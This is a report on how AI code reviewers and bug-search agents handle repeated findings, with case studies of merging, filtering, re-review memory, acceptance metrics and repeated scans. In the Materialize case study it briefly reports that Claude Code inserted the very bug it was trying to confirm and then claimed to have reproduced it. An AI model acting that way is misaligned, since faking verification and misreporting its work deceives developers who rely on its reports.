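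A tool can keep one of the original findings instead of rewriting them. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at ByteDance that groups comments by cosine similarity and keeps one from each group at random. If the same mistake occurs in three files, the developer may see it reported in only one. The paper doesn't give the similarity threshold or report a separate test of this step.

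### A second model that merges

A language model can also decide which findings match. The strongest evidence comes from Paina and colleagues, who also used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but only to shortlist possible matches. A pair of findings was shortlisted if the similarity of their descriptions reached 0.57 or if the pair passed any of five other loose tests, such as having overlapping line ranges. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged whether fixing one would also fix the other.

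In a validation set of 17,177 pairs, about 470 made the shortlist, and experts judged only 67 of those to be true matches. A program relying on the loose tests alone would have merged the rest, about six in seven, even though they were different bugs. Over five runs, the model found an average of 97.6 percent of the true matches, and 98.8 percent of the matches it reported were correct. All of its errors were on three pairs where people could reasonably disagree about whether one fix would resolve both bugs.

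Merging the findings of ten GPT-5.6 Luna runs this accurately cost $1,007, while the runs themselves cost only about $150. It reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472. Merging would be a much smaller share of the total cost with GPT-5.6 Sol, where a single run cost $678.

Accurate decisions about pairs can still produce bad groups. If a model matches A with B and B with C, a program that joins all matched findings puts A and C together, even if they are different issues. Paina and colleagues joined findings this way but measured accuracy only on pairs. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) addresses the grouping problem by having a model examine the whole group when loose matches link more than two reviewers' claims about a paper, and split it if the claims raise different issues.

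The merging prompt needs to distinguish an issue from a type of issue. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), which also groups criticisms of research papers, uses a prompt with an instruction not to merge claims just because they are the same kind of complaint. The prompt includes pairs that should be merged, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison with a certain method and a question about why that method is missing.

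Quorum also tried a final pass by a model and found that it sometimes made up the text of a finding. A safer prompt would have the model return only numbers and reasons:

> Group the findings below that a single fix would resolve. Do not group findings only because they are the same kind of complaint. For each group, give the numbers of its findings and a short reason. Use every number exactly once. Do not rewrite the findings.

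An ordinary program can check that every number appears once and then display the original text. The merging prompt in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) similarly requires the model to account for every proposed issue and name the original issues behind each merged one.

The consolidation prompt in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) is riskier. It includes instructions to merge related issues and remove duplicates, but also to remove complaints about standard conventions and well-known results. If a finding disappears, the shorter list doesn't show whether it was removed as a repeat or as wrong.

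### Several reviews combined into one

A model can also merge several independent reviews of the same work. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models from 2025 or earlier on 1,000 pull requests, half with issues raised by human reviewers and half with none. An AI reviewer ran up to ten times on each pull request, and a model then combined the reports into one.

A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13.9 percent of the known issues (its recall), with 16.9 percent precision. Combining ten reviews raised recall to 30.4 percent and F1 from 15.3 to 21.9 percent, which implies that precision stayed at about 17 percent. Most of the gain came from the first five reviews. Combining five Gemini 2.5 Flash reviews gave a slightly higher F1 than one Gemini 2.5 Pro review and cost less.

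The combined reports were also short. One review averaged 0.78 findings per pull request, so ten reviews would make about 7.8. The combined report's recall and precision imply that it had only about 1.7 findings per pull request, not counting repeats of true findings.

However, the combining model also discarded points that it judged wrong. The study included no version that only merged repeats, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from removing them. The precision figure doesn't help, because the scoring ignores repeats of true findings but counts every repeat of a false one. Under this scoring, the worked example with 20 findings at the start of this report would have a precision of 8/16, or 50 percent.

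The experiment also had no informed reviews, so it can't show whether merging works better than prompting.

### Filters that drop unwanted findings

Greptile's reviewer had a different problem. Most of its comments were true but trivial. According to Daksh, the company's co-founder, the team could not find a prompt that reduced trivial comments without reducing critical ones. They then had a model rate each comment's severity from 1 to 10 and dropped those below 7, but the ratings were nearly random.

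Greptile succeeded with a filter based on past feedback. For each team, it stored embeddings of earlier comments along with the developers' reactions. The filter blocked a new comment if it closely resembled at least three different downvoted comments, unless it also resembled three upvoted ones. Within two weeks, the share of comments that developers acted on before merging rose from 19 percent to more than 55 percent.

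This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the filter kept the critical comments. If developers had acted on 19 of every 100 comments, the filter could have raised that rate to 55 percent by removing about 65 of the other 81. It could also have reached 55 percent by removing about 75 comments, including 5 of the 19. Daksh doesn't report how many comments the filter blocked or how many of those mattered.

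Greptile has rebuilt its product since this December 2024 account, and its later figures aren't comparable with the 55 percent. Greptile reports an "action rate" of 59 percent for version 3, while Daksh Gupta's *Greptile v4 + New Pricing* (2026) says a language model judged that developers addressed 30 percent of version 3's comments and 43 percent of version 4's.

The claim about prompting may not apply to other reviewers either. Zeng and colleagues compared a reviewer that used a simple prompt with one that used a more elaborate prompt and prepared the code changes more carefully. Averaged over three models, precision rose from 9 to 15 percent and recall from 20 to 24 percent with the second reviewer.

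Greptile's filter also targeted unwanted comments, not repeats. A second report of an important open issue would pass the filter because nobody had downvoted the first. A dismissed finding could come back several times before three similar comments had been downvoted. But unlike merging, the filter can block a trivial comment about code that no one has reviewed before.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, measured how many more bugs were missed when comments were filtered, using code changes that had later caused losses at a large video company. Each AI reviewer scored its own comments from 1 to 7 on whether they were non-trivial, whether the problem was real and how serious it was. The system dropped comments that scored 4 or below on either of the first two questions and kept the five most serious of the rest. Another model merged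 the comments of three reviewers, dropping any that only one reviewer had made. Finally, a validator rechecked the code and rescored the remaining comments.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 405B with one method of selecting the surrounding code:

| Stage | Known bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| One reviewer, low-scoring comments dropped | 33.3% | 92.0% |
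| One reviewer, five most serious comments kept | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Three reviewers, merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| Three reviewers, merged and validated | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The whole process reduced false alarms by 19 percentage points but lost nearly half of the bugs that a single unfiltered reviewer had found. The validator caused much of this loss. The percentages are consistent with a set of 45 bugs, in which case validation reduced the number found from 14 to 9.

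*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* counts every comment unrelated to the known bug as a false alarm, even if it describes another real issue. The false-alarm rate also seems to fall when the system leaves more changes without comments. With Llama 3.1 70B and a longer selection of code, the validated system found none of the bugs, yet its false-alarm rate was only 47 percent. Every comment it made must have been a false alarm, so the average can be that low only if changes without comments counted as zero.

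Validation didn't always lose bugs. With Mistral Large 2, the system found 26.7 percent of the bugs with or without the validator, while false alarms fell from 91 to 87 percent. These models are old, and a current one may well be a better validator, but confirming that would require measuring the missed bugs.

A limit on the number of comments can remove real issues that no later step can recover. In the same experiment, keeping a single reviewer's ten most serious comments preserved 32.6 percent of the bugs, while keeping three preserved 17.8 percent. If repeats count toward the limit, they push out real issues. Quorum therefore applies its limit of ten comments after merging.

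### What someone can check afterwards

A filter can lose real issues just as a prompt can, but the loss is easier to discover. If the software saves the original findings, a person can read what the filter removed. They can also try a different threshold on the saved findings without running another review.

A random sample of removed findings is enough for a rough check of the filter. If a reviewer examines 200 and confirms that every one was a repeat or a false positive, the team can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of all removed findings were removed wrongly. This check doesn't cover issues the critic never noticed.

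A finding the critic never wrote leaves no such record. If a critic with a novelty instruction returns nothing for screen 3, it may have found only old issues, mistaken a new issue for an old one, or missed a new one. To find out, the team would have to run an independent review as well, which gives up much of the saving. The entry numbers in a running issue list preserve part of the record, since someone can check whether "1" on screen 5 refers to the original progress bar fault.

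The advantage depends on what the software keeps. Quorum logs which reviewer's finding it dropped and saves findings beyond the limit of ten in its run history. A tool that saves only the final comments is no easier to audit than a prompt. (The same goes for a model that merges findings from several reviewers, such as Cloudflare's coordinator.)

Saved outcomes also let teams choose thresholds by testing them. Atlassian, a software company, trained a filter on more than 53,000 past review comments, labeled by whether developers had resolved them, then used A/B tests to set its threshold. The filter predicts which comments developers will act on, so it too addresses a wider problem than repeats.

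Repeats can help show whether someone has fixed an issue. *uReview* (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes a code reviewer at Uber that merges similar comments before developers see them. After the developer finishes, Uber runs the reviewer five more times on the final code. If no run produces a similar comment, the system usually counts the original as addressed. If the reviewer were told to report only new issues, it could omit the comment from all five runs even though the fault was still there.

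## Code reviewers in daily use

Companies that use AI to review code often run the critic again whenever a developer pushes new commits, so a repeated finding can bother the same developer several times a day. Some of these companies have published their re-review rules and usage figures. They usually measure success mainly by how often developers act on a comment, which doesn't account for issues the critic missed.

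### Cloudflare's re-review

The most detailed account comes from Cloudflare, which built a reviewer for its own engineers. When a developer opens a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), up to seven critics each check the change for one kind of issue, such as security or performance. Another model, the coordinator, merges their findings, drops those it considers false or trivial, and posts the review.

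When the developer pushes more commits, the process changes:

1. The software gives the coordinator the full text of its last review, along with its earlier inline comments and their status.
2. The coordinator omits any finding that the developer has fixed, and the software closes that finding's thread.
3. The coordinator states every unfixed finding again, even if nothing about it has changed, and the software keeps the thread open.
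4. If a developer has resolved a thread, the coordinator respects that unless the issue has become materially worse.
5. A reply of "won't fix" or "acknowledged" also settles a finding. If the reply is "I disagree", the coordinator reads the developer's reasons and either closes the thread or argues back.

This is a running issue list with a status for each entry, but the third rule is the opposite of a novelty instruction. The software treats a missing finding as a fixed one. If the prompt asked only for new issues, the coordinator would leave an open security hole out of its second review, and the software would close the thread. Under Cloudflare's rules the model repeats the finding to the software, and the developer sees one thread that stays open. (The coordinator also posts a summary with each review, so unfixed findings may still appear there more than once.)

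The coordinator might omit a finding by mistake, which would close the thread just as a fix would. Bugbot, a code reviewer from the software company Cursor, has a similar problem. KemalY's *Bugbot appears to resolve prior inline findings after an unrelated commit* describes an open comment that Bugbot marked as resolved after a commit that changed other parts of the code. A Cursor employee replied that a model compares the old and new code to judge whether the issue is gone, and sometimes wrongly decides that it is.

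A safer prompt would ask for an explicit answer about each earlier finding:

> For each numbered finding below, write "fixed", "not fixed" or "cannot tell". If it is fixed, name the change that fixed it. Then list any new findings.

The software could then close a thread only when the critic answers "fixed" and names a change that is in the new commits. If the critic left out a number, the thread would stay open, which is less harmful than closing it by mistake.

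Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 each. It made 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare does not say whether a finding repeated in a later review is counted again, so the figure of 1.2 may overstate how many distinct findings the critics made. For example, if the first review of a merge request makes two findings and the developer fixes one after each of the first two reviews, the three reviews would contain two, one and no findings. That averages 1.0 finding per review with repeats counted and 0.67 without them.

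Cloudflare also gives no recall figures and no comparison with a reviewer that lacks the memory. The company is proudest of its low override rate. Developers commented "break glass" to override the reviewer in only 0.6 percent of merge requests. But they need the override only when a review blocks the merge, and the approval rules deliberately lean toward letting changes through, so many false positives could occur without an override. The figures do show that this kind of memory is practical at a large scale, at an average cost of $1.19 per review.

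### Which decisions the critic can see

A critic can respect a developer's decision only if the software passes that decision to the critic. The three products below differ considerably in how they handle this.

| What the developer does | Cloudflare | Bugbot | Copilot code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the issue unfixed | Restates the finding and keeps the thread open | Usually keeps the thread open, but may close it by mistake | May repeat the comment |
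| Resolves the thread | Respects this unless the issue worsens | Should not raise the finding again | May repeat the comment |
| Replies that the finding is wrong | Reads the reasons, then agrees or argues | May not take the reply into account | Cannot see the reply |

The Bugbot entries come partly from a forum thread, *Bugbot should filter out previously resolved/dismissed issues*. One user kept getting versions of the same finding over several weeks, despite replying each time that the code was correct. A Cursor employee explained that Bugbot checks whether someone has resolved or dismissed a thread, and that a plain reply might not count.

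Another user in the thread had dismissed a warning about a program that updates a record's status before an operation that can fail. Bugbot then flagged the same pattern elsewhere, ten times in one file. As a workaround, Cursor suggested a written project rule telling Bugbot not to flag that pattern in Elixir files. Like any dismissal recorded without its reason, the rule could also hide real issues, in this case places where the operation really can fail.

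Even a resolved thread doesn't show whether the finding was fixed, declined or false, and a critic should treat these cases differently. GitHub added a menu of reasons for resolving a comment, with the matching options "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". But GitHub describes the menu as feedback for its product team and does not say that Copilot receives the chosen reason at the next review.

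### New comments on old code

Bugbot's users also complain of the opposite problem, that it keeps reporting new findings about code it has already reviewed. In *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass*, one user describes fixing three rounds of issues that had all been in the original commit, and concludes that the tool was slowing the team down. In *Re-run inconsistency with BugBot, any update?*, Alvin reports a several-week trial in which some merge requests needed 19 to 30 runs. The developers trusted the findings but could not treat a clean review as a sign that the code was ready.

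GJ_DW, in *Bugbot drip-feeds issues across rounds instead of surfacing all findings at once*, counted the comments on one pull request. There were 16 over nine rounds, and GJ_DW says that Bugbot could have made 12 of them in the first. That total includes two comments that Bugbot did make in the first round and three repeats. Sorting the comments by the round-by-round list gives a clearer picture:

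| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Made in the first round | 2 |
| Made later, about code that was there from the start | 7 |
| Repeat of an earlier comment | 3 |
| About code added later | 4 |

A novelty instruction that worked perfectly would have removed only the three repeats, because the seven late findings were new. This evidence comes from a single large pull request with 114 changed files, and GJ_DW does not say how many of the comments were correct.

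Chance alone can produce late findings. Suppose a critic has a 20 percent chance of noticing a particular bug in each run. It will probably miss the bug the first time, but over nine runs it has an 87 percent chance of finding it. If three such bugs remain, about half of all runs will find none of them (0.8³ is 51 percent). A clean review would then be weak evidence that the code has no bugs, as Alvin's team found.

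A Cursor employee told Alvin that the cause was mostly this kind of variation, but then gave a different explanation, that a model asked for ten problems will find ten and, if asked for ten more, will "scrounge up 10 more". Late findings may be as good as early ones if they result from variation, but will tend to be worse if they result from a demand for more. In Song's experiment, second reviews done without a request for new errors were about as accurate as first ones, apart from their repeats. Nobody in these threads compared the late findings with the early ones, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes to Bugbot's late findings.

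Cursor's remedy was to limit which code the critic reviews. *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, 2026) announced an option in June to review only what has changed since the last review. This is now the default, according to Cursor's product documentation (*Bugbot*). Bugbot also avoids duplicates by reading the existing comments on a pull request, which serve as a memory of earlier findings.

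Limiting comments to new code can remove far more than repeats. If Bugbot had commented only on new code in GJ_DW's pull request, it would have made 6 comments instead of 16, dropping the 7 late findings along with the 3 repeats. If all 13 distinct findings were real issues, the developer would have heard about fewer than half of them. A team that wants a short review of each small fix may accept that, especially if it runs a full review before merging.

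Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for another AI reviewer, suggests a compromise: a team can instruct the critic to post only important new comments after its first review. The critic would still report a serious bug that it missed the first time, but a one-line fix would no longer lead to another round of style comments. Anthropic gives no measurements for this rule, which depends on the critic judging severity well. In 2024, Greptile found its own model's severity ratings nearly random.

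### Lists of what not to report

Cloudflare gives much of the credit for its short reviews to another part of each specialist critic's prompt, a list headed "What NOT to Flag". The security critic's list includes theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions, issues in unchanged code that the merge request does not affect, and suggestions to use a different library. The company says that without such lists, developers get a flood of speculative warnings and learn to ignore them.

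These lists resemble a record of dismissed findings, except that a person has turned the dismissals into general rules. Cloudflare did not publish a comparison of reviews with and without the lists, and other companies have found that prompting for restraint can make a reviewer report too little.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns about instructions such as "be conservative" and "don't nitpick". Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as before and find the bugs, then leave out those it considers below the stated bar. Precision usually rises, but measured recall can fall. The guide recommends asking for every finding with a confidence level and a severity, then filtering them in a separate step. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the advice for the next model.

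Kaplan writes in *Building a better Bugbot* that early versions of Bugbot needed restraint to keep false positives down. In the fall of 2025, the team switched to an agent that decides which parts of the code to investigate. This agent was too cautious, so the team wrote more aggressive prompts that encouraged it to follow up every suspicious pattern and to report an issue when in doubt.

A test by the review company CodeRabbit seems at first to support the warning. Flores and Vijay (2026) ran Opus 4.8 on 100 open-source pull requests, and it produced 29 critical findings, compared with 35 from the mix of models CodeRabbit was using at the time. Their working explanation is that Opus 4.8 followed conservative wording in the prompts too literally.

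Their other counts fit this explanation poorly. Major findings fell from 119 to 81, but minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled, and a conservative critic should drop those first. Opus 4.8 may have rated the same issues as less severe. That would also explain why it did about as well as the old mix at catching what a senior reviewer would flag (61 percent of pull requests, compared with 62). The drop from 35 to 29 is also small enough to be chance. Flores and Vijay recommend removing the conservative wording but give no figures for a run without it.

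The advice from Cloudflare and Anthropic conflicts less than it appears to. "Be conservative" leaves the threshold for reporting undefined, while "issues in unchanged code" is a category that a person can check. Anthropic also recommends a concrete threshold when a single pass must both find and filter issues. Its *Code Review* documentation includes a sample "Do not report" list, which the software gives to every agent in the review as highest-priority instructions.

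Some entries are much safer than others. Telling a critic to skip generated files loses nothing if nobody edits those files by hand. Telling it to skip "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions" is more dangerous, because the critic has to judge what is unlikely, and many real security holes need an unusual combination of circumstances.

### Past review discussions in the prompt

Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes a memory that covers a whole project. When the company's critic receives a pull request, the software looks up the linked ticket in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, and searches for similar past tickets from the same repository. If it finds a close enough match, it adds the earlier pull request's code changes and review discussion to the prompt.

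In one case, the critic was reviewing software for a sensor. An earlier pull request had corrected a type declaration for a neighboring sensor, and the critic pointed out that the new code used the old form. Here the history gave the critic an additional issue to report, whereas a running issue list is meant to keep it from reporting the same issue again. These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about prompts against repeats, but they are among the few that compare a code reviewer with and without a record of earlier reviews.

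Atlassian first tested the idea on past cases whose human review comments it already had. Of 2,620 cases linked to a ticket, 220 had a close enough match. The critic reviewed these with and without the added history:

| Measure | Without history | With history | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| Recall | 7.3% | 9.8% | 0.21 |
| "Perfect" precision | 1.4% | 4.5% | 0.03 |
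| "Perfect" recall | 5.5% | 9.1% | 0.06 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the history had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the difference in "perfect" precision, which Atlassian does not define, has a p-value that low. If each case scores 0 or 1 on this measure, the result comes from about 3 successes without the history and 10 with it. Atlassian also tested the code changes alone and the discussions alone, making twelve comparisons. One low p-value among twelve could easily be luck.

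Atlassian then added history from other repositories. The gain in recall shrank to less than one point, but precision rose from 5.6 to 8.0 percent, almost exactly as much as with history from the same repository. Atlassian concluded that the improvement had "evaporated", which is mostly true of recall but not of precision. The samples are too small to show which source of history is better.

The larger test ran on customers' pull requests from March 5 to 12, 2026. Developers acted on 31.9 percent of the critic's comments in 7,777 control runs and 41.9 percent in 875 runs whose prompts included both code changes and discussions.

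These two groups are probably not comparable. The experiment had 15,616 runs, so 7,839 were outside the control group, about as many as inside it. This suggests that the software split the runs evenly and that the 875 are the runs in the test half for which it found a suitable past pull request. Pull requests with such a match have a linked ticket and a close precedent. They may come from better-organized teams or involve more routine work, so developers might have acted on more of the comments even without the history.

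A fairer comparison would use only the control runs for which the software would also have found a match. Comparing the whole test half with the whole control group would also be fair, but the effect would be hard to see because a gain of 10 points in 875 of 7,839 runs raises the average by only about 1 point. Atlassian reports neither comparison. An earlier test on Atlassian's own code showed a similar gain, from 45.9 to 59.3 percent, but only 34 runs received the history.

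If the groups are comparable, the result would be a real improvement, not just an effect of making fewer comments. The critic made 2.11 comments per run with the history and 2.28 without it. Multiplying these by the rates at which developers acted on comments gives about 0.88 comments per run that they acted on with the history, up from 0.73, and 1.23 that they did not, down from 1.55.

### What acceptance rates can show

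Companies use "resolved" for several different events. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes three of them: applying a suggested edit, closing a thread, and repairing the fault. The fault can remain after the edit is applied or the thread is closed.

The published rates measure different things. At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8 percent of automated comments. Bugbot's rate is above 70 percent, according to Kaplan, but a model decides at the time of merging which bugs the code's author has fixed. When the team checked examples with the authors, the model was nearly always right. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 38.7 percent at Atlassian, where a comment counts if the developer changes the lines in question and resolves the issue in the next commit. Because the measures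 differ, these rates don't show that Atlassian's critic is half as good as the other two.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also found that developers acted on 44.5 percent of comments written by people. Since more than half of human comments led to no immediate change, an AI comment that leads to none is not necessarily false. Some comments get no response at all. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 45 percent of developers said that code authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time.

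As with precision, removing repeats can lower the acceptance rate. Suppose a critic makes ten comments, four of them about the same bug. The developer fixes the bug and ignores the other six comments, so the acceptance rate is 40 percent. If the software removes the three repeats, the rate falls to 1 in 7, or 14 percent, and the critic looks much worse on the dashboard. A team that changes how its critic handles repeats should count distinct issues before comparing rates.

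The number of accepted comments is useful alongside the rate, and Kaplan reports both for Bugbot. Between July 2025 and January 2026, its rate rose from 52 to over 70 percent, while the average number of bugs it flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled, from about 0.2 to 0.5, an increase that a stricter filter alone could not have caused.

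Neither number includes missed issues. CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) measures them using about 100 known issues from real pull requests, averaged over three runs. At its second-highest effort setting, "x-high", Opus 5 had 39.3 percent precision on the comments that CodeRabbit's system classed as actionable, compared with 35.2 percent for the company's usual mix of models. It caught 55.2 percent of the known issues, compared with 61.1 percent for the mix. A team that tracked only how often developers accepted those comments could well have considered Opus 5 an improvement, even though it missed about six more of every hundred known issues.

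## Case reports of long bug searches with a running list

Some developers have an AI agent search a whole codebase for bugs, then repeat the search to find what it missed. One pass can miss many bugs. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94 percent of the security bugs in C files with one each, but only 46 percent in files with nine. That model is old, but *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* describes a similar weakness in Claude models from 2026, which reported a few instances of a repeated flaw in one web app and missed others.

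Three developers described repeated searches with a running issue list in 2026, and a fourth repeated an audit without one. None of them ran the same search with and without a list, so it's impossible to tell from their accounts how much the list contributed.

### Known bugs in the prompt

Felsing (2026), in *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, describes the system at Materialize, a database company. A script gives Claude Code one pull request, commit or source file at a time, each in a fresh session. The script also goes through every source file repeatedly, and on later passes the prompt includes the file's known, unfixed bugs. Before the team added these to the prompt, the agent kept rediscovering the same bugs. Felsing hopes that skipping known bugs also gives the agent a better chance of finding serious, less obvious ones.

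The agent then compares each new suspected bug with the open bugs in the company's issue trackers, GitHub and Linear. This second check could catch repeats that the list misses, such as a bug that someone has already reported under a different file.

Because the list contains only unfixed bugs, it doesn't stop the agent from reporting a fixed bug that comes back. Felsing doesn't say whether rejected suspicions go on the list too. If they don't, the agent may report the same false positive on every pass.

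Felsing verifies every report by hand, sometimes by running a query and sometimes by building a test with the agent's help. The agent can't do this reliably alone. Claude Code has inserted the bug it was trying to confirm and then reported reproducing it.

The searches have found hundreds of bugs that Materialize's tests had missed. That total covers every kind of session. Felsing does not report how many of the bugs came from the passes with a list, how many reports were false, or how often the agent repeated a listed bug.

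Schmidt (2026), in *Claude just got a new superpower*, used Claude Code's "/loop" command to rerun one prompt every ten minutes, telling the agent to search the code for bugs and add them to a file. The first scan added 12 entries and the second added four or five. The file had 22 entries by the fifth scan, and the fifth and sixth scans added none.

The fifth scan produced three findings, all repeats, while the first had produced 12. An independent fifth scan would probably have found many of the original 12 again. The agent's access to its earlier results had evidently changed what it reported, and this may explain the lack of new entries better than an absence of remaining bugs does. After the fifth scan, the agent wrote that further scans were unlikely to find anything. Schmidt didn't test this prediction with a fresh session without access to the file.

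Nobody had verified the 22 entries either. Schmidt calls them potential bugs and leaves the checking for later. Schmidt cites research on "self-consistency" to support repeated scans, but that method keeps the answer most runs agree on, while the bug file keeps whatever any scan reports, including every false positive.

### Two independent passes, then an informed one

*Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)* (Diniz, 2026) describes a much larger search. Thirteen Claude Code agents searched 44 Python packages with parts written in C, about 960,000 lines in all. Each agent looked for a different kind of bug.

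Edge (2026) covered the project for the news site LWN in *Using LLMs to find Python C-extension bugs*. Replying there to jorgegv (2026), *Maintainer input and code review*, Diniz explained that the analysis now runs three times. The agents in the first two passes work independently, and those in the third receive the earlier findings. The independent passes show where two agents agree or disagree about a bug.

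On the simplejson package, the second independent pass found 4 bugs that the first had missed, and the informed pass found 5 more. On a package that Diniz doesn't name, the numbers were 7 and 5. The informed pass on that package found an error-handling mistake in at least 14 places that both independent passes had missed.

These numbers are mildly encouraging for a running issue list. In *GUITAR-Bench*, the third independent run added little more than half as many new defects as the second. If Diniz is describing two separate packages, the second passes added 11 bugs in total, so third independent passes might have added about 6, compared with the 10 that the informed passes added.

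The gap could still be due to chance, and Diniz may have chosen these examples because they went well. The instructions for the informed pass also directed the agents to unexplored parts of the code, which could have helped even without a list. Diniz did not run a third independent pass for comparison or report false positives for each pass.

Verification was more thorough than in the other cases. Diniz tried to reproduce all 575 findings and succeeded with about 140. The packages' maintainers also checked many of the reports, and the maintainer of greenlet verified each one independently. Diniz estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the findings were still false after review. The rate varied between packages, and the maintainer of guppy3 found about 8 false positives in a report of 30 findings.

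Maintainers of guppy3 and Pillow also found bugs that the agents had missed. Diniz had just recently adopted repeated passes, so those packages may have had only one pass. A user of Diniz's similar tool for Python's own source code wrote in the same thread about having to deal with false positives and duplicates.

### Repairs between rounds

Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated an audit nine times without a running issue list. The audit covered the prompts for seven cooperating AI agents, 7,152 lines in eight files. Claude agents looked for contradictions, such as two files using different names for the same data field. Each round began in a new session with no memory of the last. Repeated findings were not a problem because Calboreanu had the defects fixed between rounds.

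The rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, 51 in total. A team that stopped after the fourth round, when the count had fallen to 2, would have missed the 14 found in later rounds.

Some of those later defects were probably new. For example, a fix in round 5 removed a setting, which made a changelog entry wrong, and agents found the wrong entry in round 6. The audit also changed. The auditing agents read one file at a time in the first two rounds and all eight together from round 6. They found all five mismatches between the data formats of different files in round 4 or later, once they were comparing files. In the most serious mismatch, one agent's instructions called a field "priority_score" while the next agent's called it "fix_priority". The auditing agents found this in round 8, although those in rounds 6 and 7 had also read all eight files.

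Calboreanu was the only person who classified the defects. A panel of four models later classified 18 of them from written descriptions, which tested the categories but not whether the defects were real. Claude also wrote the prompts that it audited, so it could have missed its own habitual mistakes. The study had no comparison with a single pass over all eight files and did not measure whether the repairs made the system work better.

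The audit ended after one clean round. Calboreanu recommends that future audits continue until two consecutive rounds find nothing.

### Why a clean pass is weak evidence

As Alvin's team learned with Bugbot, a clean pass, one that finds nothing new, can be luck. The repeated scans in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* show how common lucky clean passes can be. Of its 300 scans, 250 were by Claude models, which scanned ten small apps five times in each of five configurations. The scans were independent. They produced 161 distinct findings outside the reference list:

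| Scans that included the finding | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80 |
| 2 of 5 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 22 |

From these counts, we calculate that the first scans produced 71 findings in total and that, on average, the second to fifth added about 33, 23, 18 and 16 new ones. The fifth scan was still adding new findings at nearly the same rate as the fourth.

However, those last 16 findings were spread over 50 combinations of app and configuration, so in at least 34 of the 50, on average, the fifth scan added nothing outside the reference list. Someone searching a single app would usually have seen a clean fifth scan and could easily have concluded the search was finished.

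The figure of 80 one-time findings is probably somewhat too high. Two findings outside the reference list counted as the same only if they named the same line, so a bug reported at line 40 in one scan and line 42 in the next would count as two. Findings on the reference list only had to name the right type of vulnerability to match, which made them look more stable.

A finding that appears in every scan can still be false. All 25 model scans of one app reported that attackers could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query. All 25 scans of another app reported the same kind of bug, and Snyk thinks that one was real and that its own scanner missed it. Agreement between passes, which Diniz uses as a check, therefore doesn't replace reproducing the bug.

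Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort had a blind spot on the largest app. Every scan gave the same results and missed all the listed flaws that would let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. More scans with that configuration would probably have missed them too.

A critic that reports fewer findings also reaches a scan with nothing new sooner. At medium effort, Opus 4.6 made 5 distinct findings outside the reference list, and all of them appeared in more than one scan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort made 60, of which 37 appeared in only one scan. A rule to stop when nothing new appears would end the Opus search first, even though Opus found fewer of the listed vulnerabilities (68 percent, compared with 81 percent for Sonnet).

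Newer figures on repeatability are lacking. The successor study, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models against a stricter answer key but ran each configuration only once per app.

Requiring two clean passes helps less than one might expect. If each further pass has a probability *q* of finding something new, the chance of *k* clean passes in a row is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. At 95 percent confidence, one clean pass rules out only values of *q* above 95 percent, and two rule out values above 78 percent. Ruling out a *q* of 10 percent would take 29 clean passes.

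### Estimating how many bugs remain

The overlap between two independent passes gives better information than a clean pass. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population: they mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software researchers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

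Suppose a program has *N* bugs. The first pass finds *n*₁ of them, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* bugs are in both lists. If the passes are independent and every bug is equally easy to find, the second pass should find about the same share of the first pass's bugs as of all bugs:

*m*/*n*₁ ≈ *n*₂/*N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If one pass finds 12 true bugs and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together the two passes have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 distinct bugs, so about 4 remain.

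Small counts make this estimate uncertain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. It gives 19.4 here, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 14 to 25. Since 16 bugs are already known, between zero and nine could remain.

Matching mistakes also distort the estimate. If someone misses that two differently worded findings describe the same bug, *m* falls from 6 to 5. The estimated total rises to 24 and the apparent number of distinct bugs to 17, so about 7 bugs seem to remain instead of 4.

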